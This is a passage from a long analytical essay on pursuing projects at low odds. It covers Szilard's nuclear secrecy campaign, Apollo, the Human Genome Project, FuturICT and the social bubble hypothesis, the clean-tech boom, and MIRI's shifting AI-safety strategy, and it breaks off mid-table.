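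He also argued for continuing without Joliot. The other laboratories could read the French papers while keeping their own results from the French, so Joliot would eventually have to join them. But this required the others to keep withholding their results in the meantime, and Fermi was unwilling. German scientists could also still have read the French papers.

Weart lists several reasons for the French refusal, only some of which concern trust. The Paris group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. They also feared that others would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible.

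But Joliot also believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They doubted that manuscripts circulating among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. These objections would have remained even if everyone else had promised to stay silent. With the original payoffs and a 50% chance of a leak, unanimous silence is worth only

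(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −2) = 4

which is no better than publishing. If a leak is any more likely than that, a laboratory should publish even when it is certain that the others won't. Better promises might therefore have made no difference to Joliot. It is hard to know which reasons mattered most, because the evidence includes testimony that his colleague Lew Kowarski gave to an American patent board in 1967, 28 years after the decision.

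### How journals came to withhold papers in 1940

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research with possible military uses, but American physicists continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back a paper in which he argued that a reactor made of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work. He and Einstein warned the government that Szilard would publish the paper unless officials took some action.

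That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

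Other results still got out. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb, without realising that their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy with Szilard, was chairing a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a body of leading American scientists. He asked journals to send his committee any paper on fission before printing it. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled what American journals published on fission.

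This plan was easier to carry out than the one in 1939 because it needed only a few editors to cooperate. Physicists no longer had to guess whether every rival would stay silent, since the journals would hold back the rivals' papers too. But the war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. German troops were defeating France as the editors were deciding, so we can't tell whether the same committee would have worked in peacetime. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that physicists, not generals, had started nuclear secrecy, and that Szilard was the man most responsible.

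### From a $6,000 grant to a bomb project

While trying to limit what Germany learned, Szilard also tried to speed up American research. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited Einstein because they worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. The visit led to a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Szilard also thought that Einstein, unlike most scientists, was not afraid of making a fool of himself.

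The letter reached Roosevelt in October, and he appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. At its first meeting, an army officer said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget, and the officer told the physicists they could have their money. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. Fermi turned to cosmic rays in the meantime, and nobody in the United States did experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

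The sums increased as the evidence improved.

| Date | What physicists had recently learned | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1939 | Neutrons can split uranium | $2,000 loan from a friend |
| October 1939 | Fission releases neutrons | $6,000 promised by the Briggs committee |
| November 1940 | Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | $40,000 contract for Columbia |
| Late 1942 | A bomb needs only a small amount of uranium-235 | About $400 million, by the official estimate |

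Potential backers had to consider how a failure would look, as well as how likely it was. A research director at Union Carbon and Carbide told Szilard that, although he was a gambling man himself, he wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The company then refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a group of scientific advisers at its first meeting. He said that if the government spent half a million dollars without getting a chain reaction, Congress might investigate and ask why the government had listened to people who were not American citizens of long standing.

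The last increase in the table owed much to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain. Hand explains in *worriers and optimists* that many leading physicists had thought a bomb would need many tons of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. In early 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how Peierls had published the necessary theory a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it, because physicists knew the quantities only roughly. When he and Frisch put numbers in, they found that a small lump would be enough for a bomb.

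A British committee called MAUD followed up their work. In July 1941 it reported that such a bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry it. Briggs did not share the report with his colleagues. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research. Bush took over the programme and in late 1942 pushed for a full project to build the bomb. Grace quotes Wellerstein as saying that Bush would not have pushed for it unless he had thought success very likely. The project eventually cost $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

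Wellerstein therefore doubts that Einstein's letter affected when the bomb was built. He thinks some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee even without the letter. He admits that this is speculative and that the Briggs committee may have kept some scientists from moving to other war work. Grace also concludes that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

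### Is Szilard a precedent for work on AI risk?

Few successful efforts to prevent a disaster have resembled early work on AI safety, so some people doubt that such work can succeed. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for efforts with six features: the problem is new, leading scientists are not very worried, the prediction is complicated, the solution is useful for little else, there is little feedback, and work starts at least 15 years before the expected danger.

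On the page's reading of Grace's study, Szilard's secret patent is a reasonably good precedent, although the first bomb came only 11 years later. His 1939 letter is a weaker one because it came six years before the bomb and encouraged research that might have been useful anyway. The patent achieved almost nothing, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a precedent. Szilard persuaded more people once fission had made the danger more concrete and an afternoon's experiment could show whether he was on the right track.

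Grace concludes that Szilard correctly predicted a chain reaction and a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She thinks his secrecy campaign probably slowed German research in expectation, but may not have made much difference because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

Even if they are all correct, the study covers one case, which we remember largely because uranium had the properties Szilard was hoping for. He was about to give up in December 1938, and if fission had released too few neutrons, he might now be an obscure physicist with an abandoned patent. As with Capecchi's research, we can't tell from one famous case how many similar efforts came to nothing. Ord (2022) advises treating the history of the bomb as an account of a similar case, not as a precise guide, and adds that the same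 process might turn out differently a second time.

Szilard's campaign also had two aims that could conflict. He wanted to keep Germany from getting a bomb, and he wanted the United States to find out whether it could build one first. If Einstein's letter made as little difference as Wellerstein thinks, Szilard deserves little credit for alerting Roosevelt and little blame for the letter's effect on the bomb. His research had a clearer effect, because he helped Fermi build the first reactor in 1942. Reactors later produced the plutonium for the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, after Germany had surrendered.

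## The Apollo programme and FuturICT: shared enthusiasm as a source of support

Szilard struggled to raise sums as small as $2,000. Two decades later, the United States spent more than $20 billion on the Apollo Moon programme. The atomic bomb had cost about a tenth as much, before allowing for inflation.

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks that projects like Apollo win support much as shares become overpriced. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), he says that a bubble forms when people expect too much of something and respond with "unreasonable investment and efforts". He also claims that without such bubbles nobody would take large risks, and society would stagnate.

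### How enthusiasm is supposed to spread

Sornette and Monika Gisler, who writes on the history of science, call this idea the social bubble hypothesis. A project's supporters encourage one another, and their enthusiasm attracts money, press coverage and politicians. Each new backer makes the project look safer to the next. People start to think mainly about what they might gain, and together commit more than a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

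The process resembles the chain reaction that Szilard was looking for. Suppose a campaign starts with 100 backers, and every ten backers persuade eight more people. The campaign will stop growing at about 500 backers. If every ten persuade eleven, it will grow until nobody is left to persuade. *Exuberant Innovations* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) calls Apollo a "critical" bubble for a similar reason. An interest group started it deliberately, and after some encouragement it grew by itself.

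*Testing the Social Bubble Hypothesis* (Gisler and Sornette, 2021) describes four stages of a social bubble. Interest groups with inflated expectations promote an idea, public and private money flows in, new firms multiply while share prices climb, and finally interest and money run out. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) states that calling a project a bubble implies no judgment of its value, although that is hard to reconcile with calling the investment unreasonable.

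### Apollo's money and its public

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. By late July Congress had authorised a space budget 60% higher than his predecessor had requested in January. At its peak the programme employed 400,000 people and involved 20,000 companies. Gisler and Sornette compare the programme's budget with press coverage and polls.

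| Fiscal year | Apollo budget ($ million) | Share of NASA's budget | Public mood at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 | 10% | Large crowds at launches, brisk sales of space toys |
| 1963 | 617 | 17% | Newspapers and scientists question the cost |
| 1964 | 2,273 | 57% | 64–69% favour landing an American on the Moon |
| 1965 | 2,615 | 61% | A third want to cut the space budget, 16% to raise it |
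| 1969 | 2,025 | 63% | About 40% want to cut it, 14% to raise it |
| 1972 | 601 | 24% | By 1973, only foreign aid has less support |

Apollo's budget peaked in 1966 at just under $3 billion. Its rise and fall look like a bubble, but it is harder to find the expected feedback, in which press enthusiasm and money from Congress reinforce each other. The budget nearly quadrupled between fiscal 1963 and fiscal 1964, just as the press was turning against the programme. Gisler and Sornette count everyone who did not want to cut the space budget as a supporter, though willingness to leave the budget alone is hardly strong enthusiasm. By this measure, support was 66% in 1965, only slightly below the 69% of 1964, but the two polls asked different questions.

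Politicians also had ordinary reasons to vote for Apollo's funding. James Webb, who ran NASA, reported in 1965 that 94% of the previous year's spending had gone to private companies, and that $331 million had gone to cities in states with high unemployment. After Kennedy's assassination, Webb and President Johnson defended Apollo as something Kennedy had wanted. These arguments could persuade members of Congress who were still aware of the risks.

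The evidence about personal risk is mixed too. The astronaut Gus Grissom said in 1965 that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life, and a fire in an Apollo capsule killed him and two crewmates in January 1967. But John Stapp, another of the paper's examples, began using his own body to test how much deceleration people could survive in 1947, long before Apollo. Other examples are astronauts who joined NASA years after the last Moon landing. According to the paper, early and later astronauts differ little, which suggests that people who become astronauts accept such risks with or without a bubble. Most contractors kept their other business going so that they would not depend too heavily on space.

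### What officials thought of the odds

According to Gisler and Sornette, no high official at the time seemed deeply worried about the difficulty or the expense, but their own account of 1961 shows more doubt. The cost of a crewed Moon landing put Kennedy off, and he postponed a decision when Webb asked for a 30% larger budget. He changed course after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed, both in April. Even then he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the two countries go to the Moon together, and he repeated the offer in 1963.

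Webb had more to gain than anyone from a bigger NASA, yet he was among the last to support the goal. He assured Vice President Johnson that a landing was technically possible, but warned publicly that some flights would fail. Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who had been promoting a landing since the 1950s, told Johnson that the Soviets had no rocket that could send a crew to the Moon. Johnson was the real enthusiast and pressed the case on anyone who had reservations. He thought a landing was essential even if the Soviets got there first.

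None of these men gave a probability of success. The only odds in the paper come from a 1963 study, which put the chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten and said that nobody could attempt a landing with acceptable risk until late 1971. If that estimate was right and a late landing would have been worthless, spending $25 billion made sense only if an on-time landing was worth at least

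$25 billion / 0.10 = $250 billion

which was about 40% of everything the American economy produced in 1963. The real threshold was lower, because Congress voted the money year by year and could have stopped, and a landing in 1971 would still have been worth something. Carrying on may therefore have been reasonable even at those odds. But we don't know whether the officials who carried on believed them, so Apollo is weak evidence that governments will knowingly back a long shot.

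### Connecting a day's work with the Moon

Apollo relied on the work of 400,000 people, most of whom would never go near a rocket. A distant goal might not motivate someone who spent her days wiring circuits. In *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, Carton (2018) notes that talk of an organisation's highest aims can make work feel more meaningful but can also leave employees dispirited. He used documents from the 1960s to study how NASA avoided discouraging its workers.

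Carton identifies four steps by which Kennedy made the connection clearer. Together, these placed a concrete objective, the Moon landing, between daily tasks and the much vaguer aim of advancing science. When the connection was strongest, an employee who built electrical circuits thought of herself as putting a man on the Moon. The janitor in the paper's title probably never said his famous line, but according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Carton found real employees, including secretaries, who said similar things.

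They may have judged their own importance quite accurately. Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each is 99.99% reliable. The chance that they all work is about 90%. If one technician does careless work and her part is only 90% reliable, that chance falls to about 81%. Her careful work therefore adds about nine percentage points, even though she is one of 400,000 people. In a field where many groups try different approaches to the same problem, one person's careless work usually matters far less.

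Carton's explanation does not require anyone to overestimate the odds. An employee can see how her circuit would help to land a man on the Moon and still doubt that the landing will happen on time. This makes the explanation a useful alternative to the bubble hypothesis, but the evidence comes from an organisation that succeeded. His archival study also can't establish whether Kennedy's words motivated people or whether already motivated people repeated them. Talking About Organizations' *Meaningfulness of Work* leaves open how far today's leaders could use such symbols, and many projects have nothing as visible as the Moon to point to.

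### Why Apollo is a poor model for innovation

Gisler and Sornette value bubbles because they lead people to explore possibilities that nobody would otherwise pay for. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that Apollo was that kind of project. His *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (2019) compares it with X, the Google offshoot that calls itself a moonshot factory. X tries to find out quickly and cheaply whether an idea will fail, and it abandoned a promising airship because the first one would have cost $200 million. NASA did almost the opposite, agreeing to a fixed goal and date when it had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience and had not yet decided how to get to the Moon.

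NASA could do this because the plan did not rely on new scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. Its engineers took existing technology and spent enormous sums making it more powerful and reliable. When two methods would both work, they chose the better-proven and more expensive one. They tested the parts separately and then together over many flights, so landing was almost the only thing Apollo 11 had to do for the first time.

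If Haigh is right, a huge budget is weak evidence that people have lost their fear of risk, because some of the money paid for caution. An agency unwilling to fail in public would also have spent far more than one willing to lose a few missions.

The schedule still led people to take risks they should have refused. After the fire that killed Grissom, the mission controller Gene Kranz told his team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and that none of them had stood up and told the others to stop. His account fits the bubble hypothesis better than anything in the budget figures. But Kranz mentioned the schedule, and deadline pressure can keep people from objecting as effectively as enthusiasm can.

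Haigh agrees with Gisler and Sornette that Apollo was an expensive way to develop technology. It helped create a market for microchips, whose price fell from around $1,000 to about $20, but he thinks a quarter of the money would have achieved more at the National Science Foundation. He contrasts Apollo with ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. By the time Apollo ended, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth as much funding. ARPANET was useful from the start and grew gradually in response to its users' needs.

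It isn't clear, though, that Congress would have given the money to the Foundation. Apollo was partly a demonstration of American power, and if Kennedy valued that highly enough, the programme may have passed his own cost-benefit analysis. We can't say that people spent too much on a project until we know what they wanted from it.

### The Human Genome Project

Biologists began planning to read all three billion letters of human DNA in the mid-1980s. At a meeting in June 1986, Walter Gilbert estimated that this would cost about $1 a letter, or $3 billion. The estimate caused an uproar, so he suggested starting with the 1% of the genome whose function biologists knew, then the next 10%, and then the rest. Younger scientists feared that such a large project would take money from their own grants. The project formally began in 1990 and finished in 2003.

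Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010) argue in *Exuberant innovation* that the Human Genome Project was a social bubble too. Supporters promised progress against inherited diseases and cancer. When researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, they were certain that a treatment was close. Later a private company, Celera Genomics, raced the public project to finish the sequence. Biotechnology shares soared until March 2000, three months before the announcement of a rough draft. Internet shares crashed that March, so Gisler, Sornette and Woodard tried to separate the biotechnology bubble from the internet bubble.

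They conclude that the race made the public project cheaper and faster, and that governments could use bubbles to draw private money into long-term research. But the race doesn't prove there was a bubble, because two laboratories may work faster when each wants to be first, even if both judge the odds correctly. The public also played a smaller part than in Apollo, since it was still largely unaware of the project after a couple of years.

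Gisler and colleagues find further support in the consensus, by 2010, that using the results would take decades. That is good evidence that people expected cures too soon, but the project's stated goal was to read the genome, and it did. In 1988 a committee of scientists expected this to take $200 million a year for 15 years. Judged by that plan, the project looks like a sensible public investment, even though it looks like a bubble if we judge it by the cures its supporters promised.

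### FuturICT: a bubble in which most people had doubts

Gisler and Sornette studied both of those projects after they had ended, but they could watch FuturICT as it developed. In 2009 the European Commission announced a competition for research projects as ambitious as the Moon landing, with about €1 billion over ten years for each winner. FuturICT began as an idea of Dirk Helbing, a professor at ETH Zurich who had trained as a physicist. Its leaders wanted to help governments foresee financial crises and epidemics by combining huge amounts of social data with computer models. They called one part of the plan the Living Earth Simulator.

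FuturICT was one of six finalists chosen from the 21 projects that entered. More than 300 academics took on roles, almost 2,000 people registered as supporters, and over 120 institutions joined. Gisler attended its meetings as an observer, and she and Sornette also drew on 31 interviews conducted between November 2011 and August 2012, before anyone knew the result. They had unusually good access, partly because Sornette led one of the project's research areas, which also means he was not a neutral observer. They sorted the interviewees into five groups.

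| Group | Interviews | View of the grand vision | Main reason for taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 5 | Shared it fully | They ran the project |
| "Visioneers" | About 7 | Shared it | They thought society urgently needed it |
| "Science-driven" | 5 | Expected much less | Data and tools for their own research |
| "Networkers" | 6 | Had reservations | Contacts in other fields |
| "Critics" | About 7 | Rejected it | Fear of missing out, or hope that something useful would emerge |

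More than 60% of those outside the consortium said the project would not deliver what it promised, and half of those who said so thought this was normal. Even so, at least half of those outside the consortium had already put 20% or more of their time into it, with no guarantee of funding. One of the networkers valued the overtime at several tens of thousands of Swiss francs.

Gisler and Sornette conclude that people saw the risks when they thought about the project alone but acted in a group as if they had forgotten them. On that reading, FuturICT was a social bubble even though most individuals were sceptical. They base this partly on the excitement at meetings and partly on the time people gave.

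There is a simpler explanation for the time. Two of the six finalists were going to win, so suppose a researcher gives FuturICT one chance in three. If it wins, she expects funding worth €60,000 to her, and she values the people she will meet at €10,000 either way. Taking part is then worth

(1/3 × €60,000) + €10,000 = €30,000

and she can sensibly give up to €30,000 of her time to a project whose central promise she considers absurd. She also risks little if it fails. One of the scientists pointed out that an unsuccessful project would not cost him or her a job, which is the kind of security that makes researchers on tolerant grants more willing to experiment. So the time people gave shows that they wanted to take part, but not that they had lost their caution.

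One critic was betting that FuturICT had become inevitable, and that anyone who stayed out would miss the big event. This resembles a stag hunt in which some hunters don't want the stag but join because others have, which makes the hunt look more popular. A list of 2,000 supporters may then be very weak evidence of how many people believe in the project, just as the hundredth engineer to copy the others adds nothing to what the first two found.

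### Why enthusiasm was not enough

In January 2013 the Commission chose two other projects, one on the material graphene and one on the human brain. Gisler and Sornette admit that they can only speculate about why, but they note that both winners were more firmly based in the physical and biological sciences, and that lobbying may have mattered. Four of the six finalists had to lose however enthusiastic their supporters were, so the rejection is weak evidence about whether FuturICT was a bubble.

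FuturICT's supporters also did not control the money. Apollo had won over a vice president who could put pressure on Congress, while FuturICT had mostly won over academics who hoped to receive funds. They could show the Commission how numerous they were, but almost all of them would have gained from a favourable decision.

FuturICT's goal was also harder to explain. Anyone could tell whether a man had landed on the Moon, but participants complained that FuturICT had no clear definition, final product or test of success. Its leaders eventually recognised that it lacked a target like the Moon. They began to emphasise public participation more than prediction, although Gisler and Sornette think the underlying vision stayed the same. Some of the project's own social scientists feared that it would repeat the failures of earlier attempts to simulate whole societies, which had damaged the reputation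 of such models in the 1980s and 1990s.

### What the clean-tech crash left behind

Supporters of the bubble hypothesis often argue that even a collapse can leave something valuable. Most investors in internet companies lost money in 2000, but they had paid for software and cables that other firms later used. *'Salvation and profit'* (Giorgis, Huber and Sornette, 2024) makes this argument about the boom in solar power, batteries and biofuels from 2004 to 2008. Its title comes from a talk by the investor John Doerr, who described climate change as both a moral duty and the largest economic opportunity of the century.

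Venture capitalists invested a few hundred million dollars in clean technology in 2005 and $4.1 billion in 2008. American subsidies for renewable energy grew from $5.1 billion in 2007 to $14.7 billion in 2010. An index of the largest renewable energy companies more than doubled in 2007 and fell by 64% in the crash. Oil and gas had become cheaper, the financial crisis had made it harder to raise money, and investors had discovered that factories need far more time and capital than software. Investors lost an estimated $12 billion, and almost all the start-ups failed.

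The world's solar capacity nevertheless grew from 6 gigawatts in 2006 to 303 in 2016, and prices fell steeply. Giorgis and colleagues credit the bubble with much of this, because it paid for research and removed much of the technical risk. They also cite the rule that the price of solar panels falls by about 25% each time cumulative production doubles. Going from 6 gigawatts to 303 takes between five and six doublings, which by this rule would cut the price to about

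0.75^5.7 ≈ 0.19

or roughly a fifth of what it was. But the rule works in the same way whoever pays for the panels. To give the bubble credit, we would need to know how much of the production would not have happened without it, and the paper does not estimate that. One of its own examples points the other way. The start-up Solyndra spent heavily on a new type of solar cell and failed when costs fell and its product became too expensive. In that case the money went into a design that customers did not want.

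A crash can also make the next attempt harder. Apollo left behind rockets, skills and trained engineers, but NASA cancelled its last three planned landings, and the public lost interest. A critic of FuturICT worried that its exaggerated promises would backfire and that recovery would take a long time. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody records the projects that people were too disillusioned to start.

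### Recognising a bubble before it bursts

Giorgis and colleagues do have a test that could in principle identify a bubble in advance. In ordinary exponential growth, a price rises by the same percentage every year. In a bubble, each rise attracts more buyers, so the percentage itself increases, perhaps from 10% to 20% to 40%, until the growth becomes unsustainable. They look for this pattern by fitting the expected logarithm of the price at time *t* to the formula

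A + B|*t*₍c₎ − *t*|^*m* + C|*t*₍c₎ − *t*|^*m* cos(ω ln|*t*₍c₎ − *t*| + φ)

where *t*₍c₎ is the most likely date for the end of the bubble. The second term makes growth accelerate as that date approaches, and the third adds swings that come faster and faster. The other letters are numbers that the researchers adjust to fit the data.

The formula matched the renewable energy index from August 2004 to December 2007. But the researchers chose the end of that period by looking for the index's last two large peaks, which they could identify only after the crash. The formula also has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories fairly well. A more convincing test would be to apply it to many indices as the prices came in, publish every warning, and count the false alarms.

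Even a reliable price test could not be applied to Apollo or FuturICT, because neither had a share price. For projects like these, the hypothesis compares what people committed with what a cost-benefit analysis would justify, which requires an estimate of the project's chances made at the time. The FuturICT study contains no such estimate, and the Apollo study includes the one-in-ten odds from 1963 but does not weigh them against the cost. Gisler and Sornette call the enthusiasm for Apollo excessive because it did not last long after the first landing. But someone who wanted to beat the Soviets to the Moon had little reason to keep paying once the race was over, and nobody in 1961 could have used the later loss of interest as evidence.

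The bubble label also fits so many outcomes that it is hard to think of a large, popular project that could not qualify. Optimism among participants counts as a sign of a bubble, but if they are sceptical and still work hard, the bubble is said to exist at the level of the group. Poor returns do not rule out a bubble either, because they may still turn out well in the long run.

Sornette's original examples were British railways in the 1840s, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the internet boom. All are famous and all produced something, so we can't learn from them how often enthusiasm leads to a breakthrough. A fairer test would take all 21 entries in the European competition, rate the initial enthusiasm behind each, and compare what they had achieved ten years later.

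His stronger claim, that nobody takes large risks without a bubble, seems wrong for individuals. Capecchi risked his laboratory on gene targeting against his reviewers' advice, and many Canadian inventors persisted without encouragement, though some were overconfident. The claim is more plausible for projects that need thousands of people and billions of dollars. But even for the atomic bomb, which was such a project, funding increased mainly as physicists learned more about whether it would work.

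### The case for having more bubbles

Tobias Huber, one of the researchers on the clean-tech paper, and Byrne Hobart go further in their book *Boom* (2024). They argue that rich societies have stagnated because people have become too afraid of failure, and that bubbles can restart their progress. Their cases include Apollo, semiconductors and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. In each, they say, a group of believers pursued something that seemed impossible and attracted money long before it could make a profit.

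The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble* (2025), a favourable review, finds this a strong case. The reviewer accepts that society cannot have the benefits of bubbles without the losses when they burst, and thinks the risk is worth taking. The main reservation is about motives. Hobart and Huber trace stagnation to a lack of transcendent vision, and the reviewer thinks religious humility, of the kind some Apollo astronauts showed, is a better source of that vision than a wish to expand human power. The review does not discuss how many bubbles left nothing behind.

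Hobart and Huber are technology investors, and the argument suits people who can spread their money over many bets, like a funder with 50 projects. An engineer who spends ten years on a bubble that leaves nothing behind doesn't share in the gains from other bets that succeed.

Their argument is also strongest when the damage is limited to the people who chose to invest. Railway shareholders lost their savings, but the railways remained. If the Manhattan Project succeeded, however, people who had never heard of it would suffer. The review quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, as saying that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they build it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The review gives killer robots as an example of the fears that hold society back. If such a fear is well founded, a bubble is a dangerous way to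 fund the technology, because it works by getting people to stop thinking about the risks.

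## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: 25 years of work at low odds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has spent most of its existence worrying about self-improving AI, which its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, first wanted to build as fast as he could. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for such an AI. Brian Atkins, who had just sold an internet company, asked him whether a team of reasonable size could build it. Yudkowsky said it would take thirty years and a Manhattan Project. A year or two later he decided that a small group could at least make a start using open-source software, and he founded the institute in 2000 with Atkins as its first funder.

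He tells this story in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), one of several essays he wrote that year about attempting things that look hopeless. About 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped that superintelligent AI would prevent such deaths. Creating it an hour sooner would save about 6,000 lives, which he thought was a reasonable achievement for a career. He was not yet thinking about the dangers. By 2008 he called the open-source strategy "entirely wrong".

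MIRI (2025) leaves out this beginning and describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as research on building such AI without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky kept working on the same subject, but his aims, methods and reasons for continuing all changed, so MIRI is not a case of people sticking to one plan for 25 years.

| Period | Main work | Why it seemed worth continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Building AI sooner | Every hour gained would save thousands of lives |
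| 2008 | Working out how to make AI safe | Problems that look impossible may look easier after years of work |
| 2022 | Less research, after a programme failed | Any improvement in the odds of survival counts, however low they are |
| 2024 to 2026 | Public warnings and policy | Governments might agree to stop |

### Problems that look impossible

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says people use "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they have a proof, such as the physicists' proof that no arrangement of gears will run forever. More often they mean that they can't see how to do something. A newcomer to a confusing subject can't see how to solve any of its hard problems, or how much work will remain once the confusion clears. Yudkowsky thought he had at first overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in AI. People who declared those problems impossible never worked on them long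 enough to find out.

To him, persevering therefore meant not giving up on a problem in the first few seconds, and then staying with it for years when other work would bring more reward. It also meant working long hours, which he had never managed.

The work kept growing, though, because he took on problems he had previously dismissed, such as making AI safe. He admits that he would probably have "burst into flames" if he had seen all of it at the start, so by his own account, underestimating the job helped him begin it.

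One weakness of the argument is that Yudkowsky had not solved these problems, so he was judging their difficulty by how they looked to him. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem may find it less frightening because they understand it better, or simply because they have got used to it. The open-source plan had also made building AI look slightly less impossible to him, and he later called that plan entirely wrong.

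He thought most people should stick to the possible. This work puts years of your life at stake, he wrote, and "you can lose". He also thought that knowing when to lose hope is an important skill, but he gave no rule for when to do it.

### Did MIRI have a medium chance?

People deciding whether to give MIRI money wanted to know how likely it was to succeed. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a critic worried that Yudkowsky seemed to consider himself nearly the most important person in history, and said many outsiders had the same impression. The critic soon softened the charge after finding an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities, and wrote in 2014 that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

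One reader replied that the importance of Yudkowsky's work depended mostly on claims about the world, such as that AI was dangerous and that someone could make it safe. The only claim about Yudkowsky himself was that his work contributed something. If the other claims were true, even a small contribution would matter a great deal. This is a fair defence against the charge of delusion, but a donor choosing between causes also needs to know the size of the contribution.

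In 2013 Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued in public about whether MIRI had a "medium" chance of success. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to estimate such probabilities. He distrusted people who judged MIRI by how similar projects usually turn out, because he thought their reasoning would also have ruled out Apple, Google and several unlikely things he had done himself, such as attracting winners of mathematics olympiads to the institute with Harry Potter fan fiction.

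Shulman answered that Apple would have fared quite well under such rules. Statistics on start-ups, combined with the opinions of good investors, would have given its founders a medium chance of a decent success and a 1-in-1,000 to 1-in-100 chance of an enormous one. Yudkowsky had also picked both companies after they succeeded. His own record included failures such as a commercial software venture and an early plan to build AI before the nanotechnology wars he expected by 2015.

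One surprising success can greatly raise the estimate of someone's chances on a harder problem and still leave it low. Suppose that one in 1,000 talented people has a 50% chance of solving alignment and the rest have none, and that all of the exceptional people but only 5% of the others could write a hugely popular novel. If somebody writes one, the chance that they are exceptional rises from 0.1% to about 2%, so the chance that they solve alignment rises to about 1%. That is a twentyfold increase, so Yudkowsky is right that the change is big. But 1% is still far below 10%, which Shulman thought would require much more evidence.

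Shulman said he would stop complaining if MIRI's small team produced two advances as important as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI should not reveal advances that large to the public, and asked what lesser result would change Shulman's mind. Secrecy might be wise if the results could help someone build a dangerous AI, but it also denies outsiders the best evidence they could have.

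The two also disagreed about motivation. Salamon recalled Yudkowsky saying something like this in earlier conversations: he would find it hard to do his best research while giving it a 1% chance of success. She had never heard him endorse a belief he knew to be false, and he denied ever doing so, but she had been a little afraid to ask about the odds in case it hurt his motivation. Yudkowsky said the question annoyed him because it forced him to look arrogant, and that he would rather go ahead and let people debate the probabilities afterwards. This may suit a researcher who has already made up his mind, but donors have to choose between projects beforehand, as one reply pointed out. They will have even less information if colleagues avoid the subject to spare a leader's feelings.

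### Measuring work in bits

MIRI began a new research push in 2017. According to MIRI's later account, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had much hope in it.

The failure did not force MIRI to close. Its spending peaked that year at $7.7 million, and donors gave enough in 2020 and 2021 that it did not hold another fundraiser until 2025. It had time to look for other work, like a scientist on one of the more tolerant grants.

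On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested aiming to die with slightly more dignity instead. Some readers wondered whether he was joking. According to a later comment, which he and Soares endorsed, the only jokes were the title, which called this MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer.

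Dignity has an exact definition in the post. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the dignity a project adds is

log₂(odds after the project / odds before it)

A project that doubles the odds therefore adds one unit, or bit, whatever the starting odds, and one that halves them subtracts one bit.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
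|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
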